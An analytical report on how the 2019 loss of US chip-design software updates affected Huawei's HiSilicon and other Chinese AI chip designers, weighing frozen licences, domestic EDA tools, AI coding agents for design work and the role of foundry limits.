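| AI search for tool settings | Absent | Present | Present | 180 Cerebrus tape-outs by early 2023 (Kundojjala and colleagues) |
| Language-model assistants | Absent | Absent | Present | Synopsys, September 2025 |
| AI agents that run the tools | Absent | Absent | Absent | ChipStack launch, February 2026 (Bloomberg) |

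An HBM4 block that Cadence sold in 2025 helps a designer only if the designer had already licensed the right version for its chip and process.

### Which gaps stop a design

A missing function blocks a design when the sign-off tools can't evaluate the process without it, as with GAAFETs and backside power. Without the right models and extraction, a team can't show that its 2nm or A16 chip meets the foundry's requirements. Hiring more engineers doesn't help unless they write new sign-off software and the foundry accepts it, though the team can still choose an older node. Missing support for GAAFETs or backside power doesn't yet affect a company that only has access to SMIC's FinFET processes.

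Interface blocks are harder to classify. A start-up without an HBM block for its process probably has no competitive accelerator. Huawei can assign a large analogue team to the problem and pay for test chips, so it is more likely to face a delay and a slower connection. New multi-patterning rules also fall in between, since SMIC could substitute stricter rules that old tools can check. But if N+3 needs many such substitutes, its wires may be so far apart that the node has little advantage over N+2.

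Without the other features in the table, designs take longer or chips are larger or use more power. MediaTek's 5% reduction in area is about as much as TSMC promises customers who move from A14 to A13, so losing the AI search for settings is comparable to missing a small step within a node. An accelerator that uses 6% more electricity is still worth building if the buyer can't get a better one. The agents could matter more because they save months, and a team that finishes every project half a year late falls further behind with each generation.

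A designer with software from 2019 has every design function needed for a working accelerator on SMIC's 7nm process, provided that it also has the necessary interface blocks. The same software cannot be used to design chips for TSMC's 2nm process.

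## What happened to designers who lost vendor support

HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design arm, is the closest real case to a designer working with 2019 software. It lost vendor support in May 2019 and has kept releasing advanced chips for phones and AI data centres. Its record is hard to interpret because Huawei also lost its foundry, and because finished chips aren't labelled with the software used to design them.

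### Huawei from 2019 to 2026

HiSilicon depended heavily on American software before the ban. Synopsys (2009) announced that HiSilicon had chosen it as primary EDA partner for verification and physical design, in a deal that also covered ready-made circuit blocks. Ansys later announced a multiyear agreement for HiSilicon to use Ansys RedHawk-SC for power sign-off at all advanced nodes, including 7nm and 5nm.

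On 15 May 2019, the US government announced that companies would need a licence to export American technology to Huawei. By 20 May, Google, Intel and Qualcomm had stopped supplying the company, according to The Economist's *Holding out on Huawei*. CDRinfo's *Huawei Loses Access to Chip Design Updates from Synopsys* relays a Nikkei report that Synopsys told employees to suspend updates and put new sales of circuit blocks on hold. Arm, the British company that licenses processor designs, told staff they could no longer send Huawei code or updates, or even "engage in technical discussions", according to instructions quoted in Design & Reuse's *Arm Deals Massive Blow to Huawei*.

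It is hard to judge the cut-off's effect from the first chips released after it, because HiSilicon had already finished designing the Kirin 985 and Kirin 990 phone processors, as Gizchina's *Huawei Kirin chip designer stops providing updates* (2019) reported on 1 June. TSMC also still manufactured HiSilicon's chips. Huawei was the only customer for N7+, TSMC's first EUV process, and one of the first for the 5nm process N5, alongside Apple, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis's teardown report *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026). HiSilicon's last flagship phone processor from TSMC, the Kirin 9000, used N5. TSMC stopped producing chips for Huawei in late 2020, about a year and a half after the vendors stopped providing updates.

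Huawei then bought phone processors from Qualcomm, which could sell it only 4G versions. In 2023, Huawei returned to its own designs with the Kirin 9000S. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s (SMIC 7nm, N+2) Process Flow (Full) Analysis* identified the chip's manufacturing process as SMIC's N+2, a 7nm process that doesn't use EUV. Huawei followed it with two more phone processors made on N+2, the Kirin 9010 and 9020.

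Huawei says that its first Ascend AI chips date from 2018 and 2019, and that the Ascend 910C became better known in 2025 as it deployed the chip on a larger scale. The 910C is poor evidence of what Huawei could design for a Chinese foundry, because many of its logic dies reportedly came from TSMC. A teardown also found memory from Samsung and SK Hynix in the chip, and the research group Epoch AI reports that Huawei stockpiled and smuggled large amounts of logic wafers and memory in 2024 and 2025.

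Its successor, the Ascend 950PR, is better evidence. Huawei launched it on 20 March 2026 and advertised 2.8 times the performance of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip for the Chinese market, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Debuts Atlas 350 on Ascend 950PR with In-house HBM*. SMIC makes the 950's logic dies on its N+3 process. The same dies go into the 950DT, a version with faster memory that Huawei planned for the last quarter of 2026. In September, Huawei brought forward its next AI chip by nine months, according to Cooter's *Huawei aims to deliver faster AI chips, faster* (2026).

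N+3 had first appeared in a phone. In December 2025, TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified it in the Kirin 9030 and judged it well short of the 5nm processes TSMC and Samsung offer. On 1 October 2026, Huawei presented the Mate 90 phones, the most expensive of which use the Kirin 9050 Pro (Chu, 2026, *Chinese tech giant Huawei unveils Mate 90 series smartphones*). That chip has two dies stacked face to face, a method Huawei calls LogicFolding.

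| Year | Chip | Process | Vendor updates | TSMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Kirin 990 | TSMC, 7nm class | Lost after the design was complete | Available |
| 2020 | Kirin 9000 | TSMC N5 | Lost | Available until late 2020 |
| 2023 | Kirin 9000S | SMIC N+2 | Lost | Lost |
| 2025 | Ascend 910C | Many dies reportedly from TSMC | Lost | Stockpiled or smuggled wafers |
| 2025 | Kirin 9030 | SMIC N+3 | Lost | Lost |
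| 2026 | Ascend 950PR | SMIC N+3 | Lost | Lost |
| 2026 | Kirin 9050 Pro | SMIC N+3 and N+2, according to teardowns | Lost | Lost |

### How good the chips are

The Kirin 9030, made on SMIC's N+3 process, has about the same transistor density as chips made on TSMC's N6, a process that is several generations old. Ahmad and Wagner calculated 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre for N+3 and 107.7 million for N6. SMIC needs extra manufacturing steps to reach this density, since it appears to use quadruple patterning on the finest wires, where N6 needs only double patterning.

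The Kirin 9030 is further behind in speed and efficiency. Its fastest core does about as much work per clock cycle as Arm's Cortex-X2 from 2021. Apple's M1 from 2020 is 57% faster on integer work at similar power, about 4.5 watts. Apple's current low-power core outperforms Huawei's fastest core by 20% while drawing 1 watt. Ahmad and Wagner attribute the gap to SMIC's process and to Huawei's core designs, which they call competent but a few generations old.

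Poor design software should produce layouts with wasted area or slow wiring. The Kirin 9030 gives a rare chance to check, because its middle-sized processor cores have almost the same architecture as those in the Kirin 9020. From N+2 to N+3, SMIC reduced both the height of the standard cells and the spacing of the gates by 9.5%, which alone would shrink a core to about 82% of its former area (0.905 × 0.905). The cores actually shrank to about 78%, so the new layout is roughly 5% smaller than the scaling alone would make it.

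More than six years after losing updates, Huawei seems to have saved 5 per cent in area, as much as MediaTek saved on a die with Cadence's AI search for tool settings. The calculation is rough, because the areas come from photographs of the die, and N+3 may also let designers pack cells closer together. It gives no sign that HiSilicon's layouts are getting worse, but it can't show how they compare with what a current tool would produce from the same cells.

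The teardown did show one possible effect of restricted software. All three types of processor core in the Kirin 9030 use the same cell library, with two fins per transistor. TSMC's N6 also offers a library with three fins, and designers use these larger, faster cells on the paths that limit the clock speed. Ahmad and Wagner think the narrower choice of cells probably reflects SMIC's smaller customer base and the limits on its design software. These two causes are hard to tell apart. Ahmad and Wagner also took only a few samples, so other parts of the chip may use other cells.

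Huawei's Ascend 950DT AI chip performs about 1 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second, roughly half as many as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, with less than 4% of the total computing power of Nvidia's output. Customers still seem willing to rely on Ascend chips. DeepSeek reportedly plans to train its V5 model on the Ascend 950 in 2027 (DIGITIMES, *News tagged Ascend*, 2026).

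### How Huawei could have designed them

The Kirin 9000S surprised people in the industry partly because Huawei could no longer buy the software to design it. Dan Hutcheson, vice chair of TechInsights, asked in a webinar how Huawei had designed the chip and said there was "no way that we can tell by just looking at the chip". DIGITIMES collected several possible answers in 2023.

A former employee of HiSilicon's Belgian subsidiary gave the most specific account, saying that when the ban came in 2019, the company bought an enormous number of ten-year licences for tools that already supported 7nm. If that is true, HiSilicon has held a lawful copy all along, and the licences run out in 2029.

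The technical part of this account is credible. Vendors had supported 7nm designs since 2016, and the Ansys agreement shows that HiSilicon had a power sign-off tool for both 7nm and 5nm. The commercial part is less certain. Richardson and Aarne found that licences usually last one to three years, so a ten-year licence would be exceptional, although a company of Huawei's size that had watched the US cut off ZTE a year earlier had good reason to ask for one. Once the listing took effect, vendors could not deliver new licences without permission, so either HiSilicon received the keys before then or the purchase was unlawful. The account rests on one unnamed person at a foreign subsidiary, who may not have seen the contracts. A large advance payment might appear in a vendor's financial statements for 2019, which would be one way to check the claim.

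The rumoured multi-year contract from just before October 2022 would explain much less than it seems to, because Huawei had been on the Entity List for more than three years by then and an American vendor would have needed a licence to sign it.

Software from 2019 may even be adequate for most of the design work on N+3. The most difficult layer, with wires that repeat every 32.5nm, is mainly inside the standard cells, so the cell library's designers deal with it once and the routing tool then works with finished cells. The first layer that carries signals between cells has a pitch of 40nm, the same as on N6, and seems to need only double patterning.

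N+3 also has three vertical wires for every two gates, which complicates layout. HiSilicon's engineers and its 2019 tools had probably handled this ratio before, because TSMC used it on N7+ and in the N5 family, and HiSilicon was an early customer for both. The layout checker may be a bigger problem, since it has to confirm that SMIC can print every layer, including the finest.

Eric Chen's explanation that HiSilicon upgraded an older design is surely right in part, because every chip company reuses logic. heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* reports that N+2 is said to be a close copy of TSMC's N7, a process class that HiSilicon knew well. But the Kirin 9000 used TSMC's denser N5, so its layout could not carry over. HiSilicon had to redo placement, routing and sign-off checks for the Kirin 9000S, and these steps need software matched to the foundry. Reuse saves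 time on logic and verification, but an old simulator would have worked for those anyway.

It explains later chips even less well. The Kirin 9030 has a reorganised AI processor, a new cache arrangement and Huawei's first graphics unit with ray-tracing hardware.

Huawei may also have used its own design tools. In February 2023, Huawei's Xu Zhijun claimed a breakthrough with tools for chips at 14nm and above, according to TechNode's *Huawei claims 14nm chip design suite breakthrough* (2023). The Kirin 9000S went on sale later that year. Since a chip spends three to four months in the factory, HiSilicon must have finished the design while Huawei was publicly claiming tools only for 14nm and above. Ahmad and Wagner take the Kirin chips as proof that Huawei had domestic tools and flows by then, but Huawei could have designed the same chips with old American tools.

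Industry experts told DIGITIMES that Huawei might have used pirated software. Richardson and Aarne think piracy is the least likely route, because vendors could sue a company that sells abroad. They think the most likely route is through shell companies and other intermediaries. Their only example that involves Huawei is a failed attempt to share licences through a joint project with the chipmaker STMicroelectronics.

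In one proven case, the listed Chinese designer that kept receiving American tools was a military university, not Huawei. BIS found that Cadence's Chinese subsidiary supplied the university under an alias. According to the US Department of Justice, Cadence's head of sales in China told colleagues in May 2015 to use the university's real name only in Chinese characters, because the subject was "too sensitive". The scheme depended on help from inside the vendor, which would have been harder to arrange for Huawei because its listing was front-page news.

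In most stacked chips, such as AMD's processors with extra cache, each die holds complete blocks. In Huawei's Kirin 9050 Pro, every major block extends over both dies, with most of a core's arithmetic on the upper die and its caches directly below, according to Bùi's *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*. A signal can therefore start on one die and end on the other, and the timing tool has to follow it across. Because the dies appear to come from different processes, the tool also has to allow for the upper die running slow while the lower one runs fast.

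Commercial tools from 2019 probably couldn't do all of this. Researchers at Peking University have announced a prototype tool for LogicFolding, but it probably came too late for a phone chip due in October. Ahmad and Wagner described the prototype as recent in June 2026, when the chip's design had to be almost complete. Huawei most likely used its own software or scripts for the task, perhaps built around an older commercial router that handled one die at a time.

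Huawei's LogicFolding method seems to work. Huawei claims a 55% increase in transistor density at the same process node and a 41% cut in the power used by the fast processor cores, according to *Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro puts LogicFolding to the test* (Li, 2026). The research firm Bernstein estimated that the chip reduced Huawei's lag behind Apple from about four years to three, as reported in *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (凤凰网, 2026). Huawei's density figure divides the number of transistors on both dies by the area of one, so it is a poor measure of SMIC's progress.

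| Explanation | Best evidence | Kirin 9000S (2023) | Kirin 9050 Pro (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year licences from 2019 | One former employee; 7nm support existed by then | Plausible and sufficient | Plausible for each die, probably not for the stack |
| Reuse of older designs | Normal practice; N+2 reportedly resembles TSMC's N7 | Certain in part, not sufficient | Minor |
| Huawei's own tools | Huawei's claim for 14nm and above | Possible for some steps | Likely for the stack |
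| Unauthorized copies or intermediaries | Expert opinion; a proven case at another customer | Possible, no direct evidence | Possible, no direct evidence |

A mixture of these explanations is more likely than any single one. The ten-year licences would be enough for the Kirin 9000S, with reused logic to speed up the work, and Huawei could then have replaced or extended the old tools one at a time. If so, HiSilicon's record up to about 2023 shows what designers can do with tools that no longer receive updates, while its later record increasingly reflects what a very large company can build around those tools.

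### Cambricon, Biren and Moore Threads

Most Chinese AI chip companies are much smaller than Huawei, and some have also lost vendor support. BIS added Cambricon to the Entity List in December 2022, and Biren and Moore Threads in October 2023. Their listings also restrict what foreign foundries may make for them with American technology. Unless they had already lost access to TSMC's advanced processes, they lost it at the same time as the vendors' updates, so it's impossible to tell from their difficulties which loss did more harm.

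Products released just before or after a listing are also weak evidence of what designers can do without vendor support. Biren presented its BR100 accelerator in August 2022, more than a year before it was listed. Moore Threads launched the MTT S4000 in December 2023, only two months after its listing, so its engineers must have sent the design to the foundry while they still had full support. HiSilicon's Kirin 990 was a similar case in 2019.

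Cambricon has had longer to feel the effects and is still in business. Ahmad and Wagner expect it to supply ByteDance. They also say it may benefit from SMIC's decision, made at the government's direction, to license its N+2 and N+3 process nodes to the foundry group Hua Hong. If they are right, Cambricon's prospects depend mainly on how many wafers it can get.

The end dates of these companies' licences allow a clearer test. If Cambricon had ordinary three-year contracts, the last would have expired by December 2025, and those of Biren and Moore Threads by October 2026. None of the three had the purchasing power that HiSilicon had in 2019, or its seven years to develop replacements. Any new chip they begin designing in 2027 would need unusually long licences, Chinese software or an unlawful source. Public companies normally have to warn investors about such risks, so prospectuses and annual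 reports should reveal more about this than teardowns.

Comparing a listed company with an unlisted one on the same SMIC process would also help. Both would have the same transistors and yields, but only the unlisted designer could download current tools. The comparison would still have to account for differences in experience and budget, and for whose files SMIC supports best.

### Whether the hardware controls did the damage

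Huawei's record mostly supports Richardson and Aarne's view that analysts blamed software restrictions for damage caused by hardware restrictions, but one detail of their account needs correcting. They say the 2019 ban cut off TSMC's manufacturing along with American processors. TSMC kept working for Huawei until late 2020, so for about a year and a half HiSilicon had lost its software vendors but could still use the best foundry in the world.

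HiSilicon got a 5nm phone processor, the Kirin 9000, into production in that time. It is a demanding example because the 5nm node was new, and losing updates and vendor engineers should hurt most on a new node. HiSilicon had to finish the design by about the middle of 2020 to sell phones with the chip late that year. If the project took 18 months, it began around the end of 2018 and had several months of full support before the cut-off. But up to a year of the work, probably including most of the physical design and sign-off, came afterwards.

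After it lost TSMC, Huawei went about three years without a new flagship processor of its own. For the first part of that period, no Chinese foundry is known to have shipped 7nm-class chips. TechInsights later found that SMIC's first was a chip made on its N+1 process for a Bitcoin miner, which had been on the market since about July 2021. Huawei's Kirin 9000S came out about two years after the miner. Old design software can therefore account for at most about two years of the delay, and probably less, because a mining chip is much simpler than a phone processor and the Kirin 9000S used SMIC's later N+2 process.

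Some early reports seem to contain the error that Richardson and Aarne describe. Caixin Global's *China aims to shake US grip on chip design tools* (2020) stated that the loss of updates and technical support had "sharply curtailed" HiSilicon's capability. It appeared in late November 2020, within weeks of TSMC ending production for Huawei, when HiSilicon had no advanced foundry.

People close to Huawei blamed manufacturing too. In November 2024, *China's chip advances stall as U.S. curbs hit Huawei AI Product* (Gao and Wu, 2024) cited unnamed sources who said that the next two Ascend processors would stay at 7nm because Huawei's manufacturing partners couldn't buy EUV machines. SMIC was also struggling with poor yields. None of the sources mentioned design software. They expected Huawei's chips to stay at 7nm until at least 2026, and that forecast has held, since N+3 is still a 7nm-class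 process.

The Ascend 950 shows how the foundry limits the designer. The 910C has two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and the 950 has two of about 400. Epoch AI thinks Huawei made the dies smaller to improve yield, because the 950 depends far more on SMIC than the 910C does. In the simplest model, the share of dies without a defect is *e*^(−*DA*), where *D* is the number of defects per square centimetre and *A* is the area. With an illustrative 0.2 defects per square centimetre, 26% of the larger dies would work and 45% of the smaller ones. Each wafer would then yield about 70% more usable silicon, a far larger gain than any update to a routing tool could provide.

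Memory has been an even tighter limit. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output of computing power could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch believes this is why the 950PR uses slower memory. The chip does show that Huawei has a working memory interface on N+3. Such interfaces are among the circuit blocks that a designer without Synopsys or Cadence would find hardest to replace.

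Some of Richardson and Aarne's evidence is weaker than the rest. They write that SMIC stopped making 14nm chips within a year of the October 2022 controls because it lacked American equipment. But SMIC made the 7nm Kirin 9000S in that same year, so it can't have lost the ability to make advanced chips. The hardware controls seem to have made such chips scarce and expensive. That effect is weaker than they imply, but larger than any that anyone has traced to controls on design software.

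Old software may have hurt HiSilicon in ways that outsiders can't see. Teardowns cover only the chips that reached customers, so they don't show how many designs HiSilicon abandoned, how often it had to pay for a second set of masks, or how many engineers it needed for work that a current tool does automatically. They also wouldn't show whether Huawei spent twice as much as a competitor on each design, which Huawei could afford but a start-up probably couldn't.

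In tests of the Kirin 9030, two of the three types of processor core couldn't hold their rated maximum clock speeds, which Ahmad and Wagner attribute to limits on heat, power or stability. Inaccurate power analysis during design could cause this, but so could variation in SMIC's process or an optimistic rating by Huawei. With current design software and the same foundry, HiSilicon might have made the chip somewhat faster or finished it some months earlier, but it would still have had N+3's transistors and SMIC's yields.

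## What can replace the vendors' updates and engineers

A designer with a frozen install can use scripts to replace part of what the vendors used to deliver. Chip companies use scripts to set options, convert files and pass data between programs, and a script can often work around a known bug. For example, a script can apply AMD's workaround for the Vivado bug throughout a large design. But scripts can only call functions the program already has, so a designer with an extraction tool from 2019 needs new software to model a transistor structure that the tool doesn't support.

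### Scripts and hired engineers

The Chinese memory maker CXMT already uses an AI agent in production to automate some of this scripting. *Run, Read Back, Refine* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent, which writes scripts for Empyrean's Aether, a Chinese design platform, and for three American tools: Cadence's Virtuoso and Innovus, and Synopsys's Custom WaveView. The agent looks up the tool's commands, runs its script in a test copy of the program, reads the result and tries again. It completed 76.5% of 449 tasks, while the same language model without documentation or access to the tools completed 19.7%.

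The agent learns how a tool behaves by running it, so it should work about as well with an old version as with a new one. It also doesn't need an American language model, since all six models Liu and colleagues tested were Chinese. They checked whether each script did what the task required, but not whether the resulting design would pass the layout checks, so engineers still have to find out whether the chip can be made.

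The agent solved 82.5% of the tasks on Empyrean's Aether and 59.1% on Cadence's Virtuoso, although both sets of tasks covered the same functions. It did worse on Virtuoso partly because Virtuoso's error messages almost never give the line where a script failed. Customers stay with Cadence partly because leaving means rewriting years of accumulated scripts. If agents can do most of that work, switching becomes cheaper.

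Software can't easily replace engineers who used to work for the vendors. Huawei set out to hire scores of experienced engineers to work on its own tools, according to Bloomberg's *Huawei Touts Progress Replacing Chip Design Software Led by US* (2023). An application engineer who changes jobs still knows which settings work and which functions to avoid. That knowledge should stay useful for years on N+2, where the tools and the process change little. But the engineer loses access to the vendor's developers and to other customers' bug reports, and can't lawfully bring the source code.

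For N+3, SMIC's newest process, a former vendor engineer now at a Chinese company may be more useful than a current vendor engineer. The vendors can't freely work with SMIC, so their staff have had little lawful opportunity to learn the process. An engineer at a Chinese company can work directly with SMIC's process team, unless US rules on American citizens and residents prevent it. Still, there are only scores of these former vendor engineers, compared with thousands of engineers at Cadence.

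### Rule decks for Chinese checkers

To replace Calibre, a designer needs another layout checker and a foundry that supports it. The foundry has to provide a rule deck in the new checker's language and confirm that its results match. Empyrean's Argus is one candidate. Cao (2026), in *China’s chip design software firms back Huawei’s new scaling law*, reported in June that Empyrean had unveiled Argus as a checking platform for three-dimensional chips.

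AI agents can do some of the slow work of writing the deck. *Rule2DRC* (Kim, Byun and colleagues, 2026) gave language models 1,000 layout rules in plain English and asked for scripts that an open-source checker could run. It tested the scripts on 13,921 small layouts, some of which broke a rule by the smallest possible margin. The best model wrote a correct script for 32.5% of the rules on its first try. This rose to 63.8% when the model wrote 20 versions of each script and a second agent chose among them using layouts that the agent had invented.

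That isn't good enough for a commercial deck. If a process had 10,000 rules, about 3,600 of the scripts would be wrong, and any that missed a violation could allow a faulty layout to reach the masks. The rules in the test were also simpler than those of an advanced node, since 310 came from SkyWater's 130nm process and the rest were synthetic. However, the test used small, freely available models, and much stronger ones exist.

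Kim and colleagues gave the agents in this test no layouts with known results, because producing such layouts normally takes an expert or a working deck. But if SMIC has a working Calibre deck for N+2, as seems likely, it can run both checkers on millions of test shapes and send every disagreement back to the agent. This should make translating existing rules fairly quick. It won't help with a new N+3 rule that SMIC's copy of Calibre can't express, because there would be no trusted result to compare against.

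### Chinese tools in late 2026

Chinese vendors have advertised tools for advanced nodes for years. DIGITIMES reported that by 2023 Empyrean claimed full support for 7nm, and Primarius, which sells software for modelling transistors and simulating circuits, claimed support down to 3nm. Such a claim may mean only that one program can read the process's files. Designing an accelerator requires a full digital flow, from synthesis through placement and routing to sign-off. The best proof that a flow works is a production tape-out, after which the foundry makes the chip in volume.

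More than three years after claiming full support for 7nm, Empyrean, China's largest EDA company, was still using acquisitions to fill gaps in the central steps of digital design. Its latest deals target verification, placement and routing, and logic optimisation, according to *Empyrean's EDA acquisitions could give Korean chip designers cheaper tools* (Li, 2026). It plans to pay about 219 million yuan for control of Easy-Logic, a specialist in logic optimisation, according to *China's Empyrean Tech targets digital EDA gaps* (Li, 2026).

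Chinese tools are further along in simulation, as one would expect of a step that needs almost nothing from the foundry. Huawei executive Diao Yanqiu (刁焱秋) said in September 2026 that Chinese verification tools had overtaken foreign ones in speed and capacity, according to 紫牛新闻's *合见工软发布下一代EDA智能体及三维设计产品* (2026). The article is publicity for UniVista and gives no measurements, but Huawei uses UniVista's simulator and was familiar with the American ones before 2019.

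UniVista has also moved into physical design. 快科技's *国产EDA再突破！国内首款三维芯片物理设计工具发布* (2026) describes UniVista's 3DIC Designer as China's first tool for the physical design of three-dimensional chips, suited to circuits of about a billion gates, roughly the scale of a single logic die in AMD's MI455X. The gate figure comes from UniVista, and the tool was only a few months old in December 2026.

Companies linked to the equipment maker SiCarrier, which has ties to Huawei, have added little to this flow so far. Its subsidiary Qiyunfang launched two programs in October 2025, one for drawing circuit schematics and one for laying out circuit boards. These replace American products too, but they can't place and route an accelerator.

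| Step | Chinese product | Best public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | UniVista UVS | On Huawei's list of tools for a stacked chip |
| Logic optimisation | Easy-Logic's software | Empyrean plans to buy control of the company |
| Placement and routing | UniVista 3DIC Designer | Vendor's launch claims, September 2026 |
| Wire extraction | Phlexing GloryEX | Part of a linked tool chain on a Huawei chip project |
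| Power analysis | Phlexing GloryBolt | Part of the same tool chain |
| Layout checks | Empyrean Argus | Vendor's announcement for 3D chips, June 2026 |
| Custom layout | Empyrean Aether | CXMT's agent writes scripts for it in production |

### Huawei's tool chain

When Huawei announced its chip design tools for 14nm and above in February 2023, it said it had built 78 tools in three years to replace foreign products. Aaj English TV's *Huawei makes breakthroughs in design tools for 14nm chips* describes the 78 as tools related to both chip hardware and software, so it is unclear how many are for chip design. Huawei planned to finish testing the tools that year and to let partners and customers use them.

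Later announcements suggest that these tools weren't a complete flow. In November 2026, He Qing, chairman of the Hangzhou EDA company Phlexing, said that Huawei had connected Phlexing's software with other Chinese tools and tested the chain on a real chip project. He called this the industry's first successful integration of a domestic tool chain, according to TechNode's *Huawei connects Chinese chip-design tools in real-world project* (2026). If he is right, Huawei had no all-Chinese flow when it designed the Kirin 9000S. This weakens Ahmad and Wagner's view that the Kirin chips prove it had one, and makes it more likely that Huawei used the old American licences.

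Phlexing's two programs cover steps that depend heavily on the foundry. GloryEX calculates the resistance and capacitance of a chip's wires, and GloryBolt checks whether the power network can supply every part of the chip. Phlexing and Huawei have also been developing a process design kit together since 2024, to suit different processes and chip structures. 凤凰网科技's *国产芯片设计软件不再“各干各的”？* (2026) reports that the partnership delivered 27 new product functions in 2025 and 37 in 2026, and plans another 30 for 2027. So for these two steps, Huawei again gets regular vendor updates matched to its processes.

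In September 2026 Diao presented "τ EDA V0.1", the set of Chinese tools for Huawei's first chip project with LogicFolding, its die-stacking method. According to 紫牛新闻, Huawei's published list names a tool and a supplier for every stage from architecture to sign-off. The project is probably the Kirin 9050 Pro, which Huawei presented a month later. If so, Chinese software contributed to a chip that went into production.

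But the list doesn't show that Huawei did without American tools. The list would look the same if a team routed each die with a Chinese program and then checked the result with an old copy of Calibre. UniVista's 3DIC Designer also came out too late to be used on the Kirin 9050 Pro, so Huawei must have used an earlier version or something else. *华为半导体EDA首席科学家黄宇：韬定律最大挑战在于EDA工具* (快科技, 2026) reports that Huawei's chief EDA scientist, Huang Yu (黄宇), in October called design tools the greatest challenge for the company's stacking approach, ahead of manufacturing.

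Other companies may have to wait for tools of this kind. In June 2026, the headline of Digital Today's *China's EDA industry joins Huawei's Tau Scaling 3D chip push* put commercialisation four to five years away. Huawei's stacked phone chip arrived within four months, but Huawei could use unfinished software with the developers there to help. Cambricon or Biren would need a product that works with far less help, and they need it now if they had ordinary three-year licences.

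### AI agents as tool developers

AI agents can already improve design software when they have its source code. In *Autonomous Evolution of EDA Tools*, Yu and Ren (2026) had agents modify ABC, an open-source logic synthesis program with 1.2 million lines of code. One agent planned the changes, and three others edited different parts of the program. After each change, the system compiled ABC, checked mathematically that the circuits it produced still did the same thing, and measured their area and speed on a set of test circuits.

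The agents improved the combined score for area and speed by about 8.3%, using about $2,400 worth of language model output. A full round of tests took two to three hours on 87 computers. Before the agents started, Yu and Ren had improved the score by about 17% by adding components from earlier research to ABC. The agents were good at refining existing methods, but their attempts at new algorithms failed more often. The agents used Claude Sonnet 4.5, and much stronger models have come out since.

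Ghose, Jang and colleagues (2026) did the same for placement and the later adjustment of gates in *Automated QoR improvement in OpenROAD with coding agents*. They had an agent read research papers and the code of OpenROAD, an open-source program for physical design, and then rewrite parts of it. One change shortened the total wire length by up to 5.9%, but the average over 12 circuits was about 2%, and two circuits got worse. Another cut power by 8.5% on average and by up to 19.4%, but lengthened the clock period by about 4%. All of these results were obtained in software with public process kits, and the 7nm kit describes a model process that no foundry runs.

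*Rewriting Bun in Rust*, by Jarred Sumner (July 2026), describes how one engineer supervising Claude ported Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, to the programming language Rust in 11 days. Bun has about 535,000 lines of code, fewer than half as many as ABC. That speed raises the question of whether a Chinese company could use agents to replace Innovus or Calibre in a few months.

Sumner had the original source code, which specified exactly what the new program should do, but a Chinese team has only the finished American program and its manuals. The team can run the same layout through the American program and its own, then compare the results. This works well for a layout checker because each shape either breaks a rule or doesn't. It helps less with a router, because routing has no single correct answer and the output doesn't explain the choices that years of tuning have gone into. A team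 that starts from ABC or OpenROAD has the source code but begins with a weaker tool.

Developers also need a real process design kit to test the software, but foundries keep their commercial kits confidential. Huawei and its partners can get these kits through their work with Chinese foundries, though an outside start-up may not be able to.

Finally, the developers have to show that the tool's predictions match real chips. Bun's developers can run a test and see the result in seconds, but a team checking a new timing tool for N+3 has to manufacture a test chip and measure it, which takes three to four months even if the design is ready. Several projects can share the cost of the masks, but AI does little to shorten the wait. Agents could therefore produce a plausible tool within months, but proving that designers can trust it would probably take at least a year or two of test chips and corrections.

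Agents can also help without changing the tool. After routing, engineers usually have to repair by hand some rule violations that the software couldn't fix. *AgentDRC* (2026) reports that a group of agents repaired up to 30.4% of such violations on the first try and 55.7% within five. These agents still need a checker to verify their repairs, so they save labour for a team with a valid rule deck but don't replace an outdated checker.

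AI agents get worse results as the work comes closer to a real chip. The survey *Agentic Electronic Design Automation* (2026) cites strong results on small layout repairs, but much weaker ones as designs grow and more rules interact. *TicTacBench* (2026) tested whether coding agents could change a circuit's logic code until it met its target speed after placement and routing. Better instructions raised their success rate by 9%, but a gap remained on industrial tasks.

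Chinese vendors also sell agents. Empyrean says its agents cut one design task from four weeks to one, according to PurePC's *Chiński gigant EDA stawia na agentową AI* (2026), and UniVista launched a set of agents for verification in September. Empyrean's figure comes from the seller, as do most of the figures for Synopsys's and Cadence's agents. But an agent that operates a design tool is much easier to replace than the tool itself, because the agent needs only the manual and a working copy of the tool. The AI features missing from a frozen install may therefore be one of the smaller losses by 2027.

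### Whether denial speeds replacement

Critics of export bans on design software argue that the bans create the market Chinese vendors need. A new EDA tool is full of bugs, and it improves only if demanding customers use it on real chips and report what goes wrong. Designers who can download the latest version of Innovus have little reason to test a new tool. Huawei could not do so after 2019, and it has since given Phlexing and UniVista advanced projects, experienced users and contact with a foundry.

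The rest of the Chinese market supports this argument. Most Chinese designers could still buy American tools, and most did. Chinese vendors had 12.5% of their home market in 2022, according to ChipInsights figures reported by DIGITIMES, and TrendForce put self-sufficiency at just above 10% for 2024. The two firms may count differently, so the share may have changed, but the figures show no rapid shift to Chinese tools. Both figures predate the letters of May 2025, which gave every Chinese designer a reason to look for a second supplier.

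Denial also costs the vendors money they could spend on research. China accounted for about 16% of Synopsys's revenue and 12% of Cadence's in 2024. Losing that revenue would hurt the vendors, but it wouldn't put Chinese companies ahead of them. Without China, Synopsys's share of the world market in 2024 would have been about 26% instead of 31%, while all Chinese vendors together had 2% in 2022. The greater long-term risk may be competition in other countries. Li suggests that Empyrean could offer Korean designers cheaper tools.

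Supporters of denial can reply that China would replace the software anyway. In 2023, when most companies could still get American tools, local governments were already subsidising designers who bought Chinese ones. Empyrean's sales grew 38% in 2022 and 52% in the first half of 2023, when there was no general ban. If the government is determined to have its own tools, continued supply may delay replacement only slightly, and it lets Chinese designers make better chips in the meantime.

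The US restricted GAAFET software in August 2022, but the number of financing rounds for Chinese EDA companies fell from 43 in 2021 to 28 in 2022. This is only weak evidence against the idea that every new restriction brings a surge in private investment, because the rule affected few designers at the time and investment may have fallen for other reasons.

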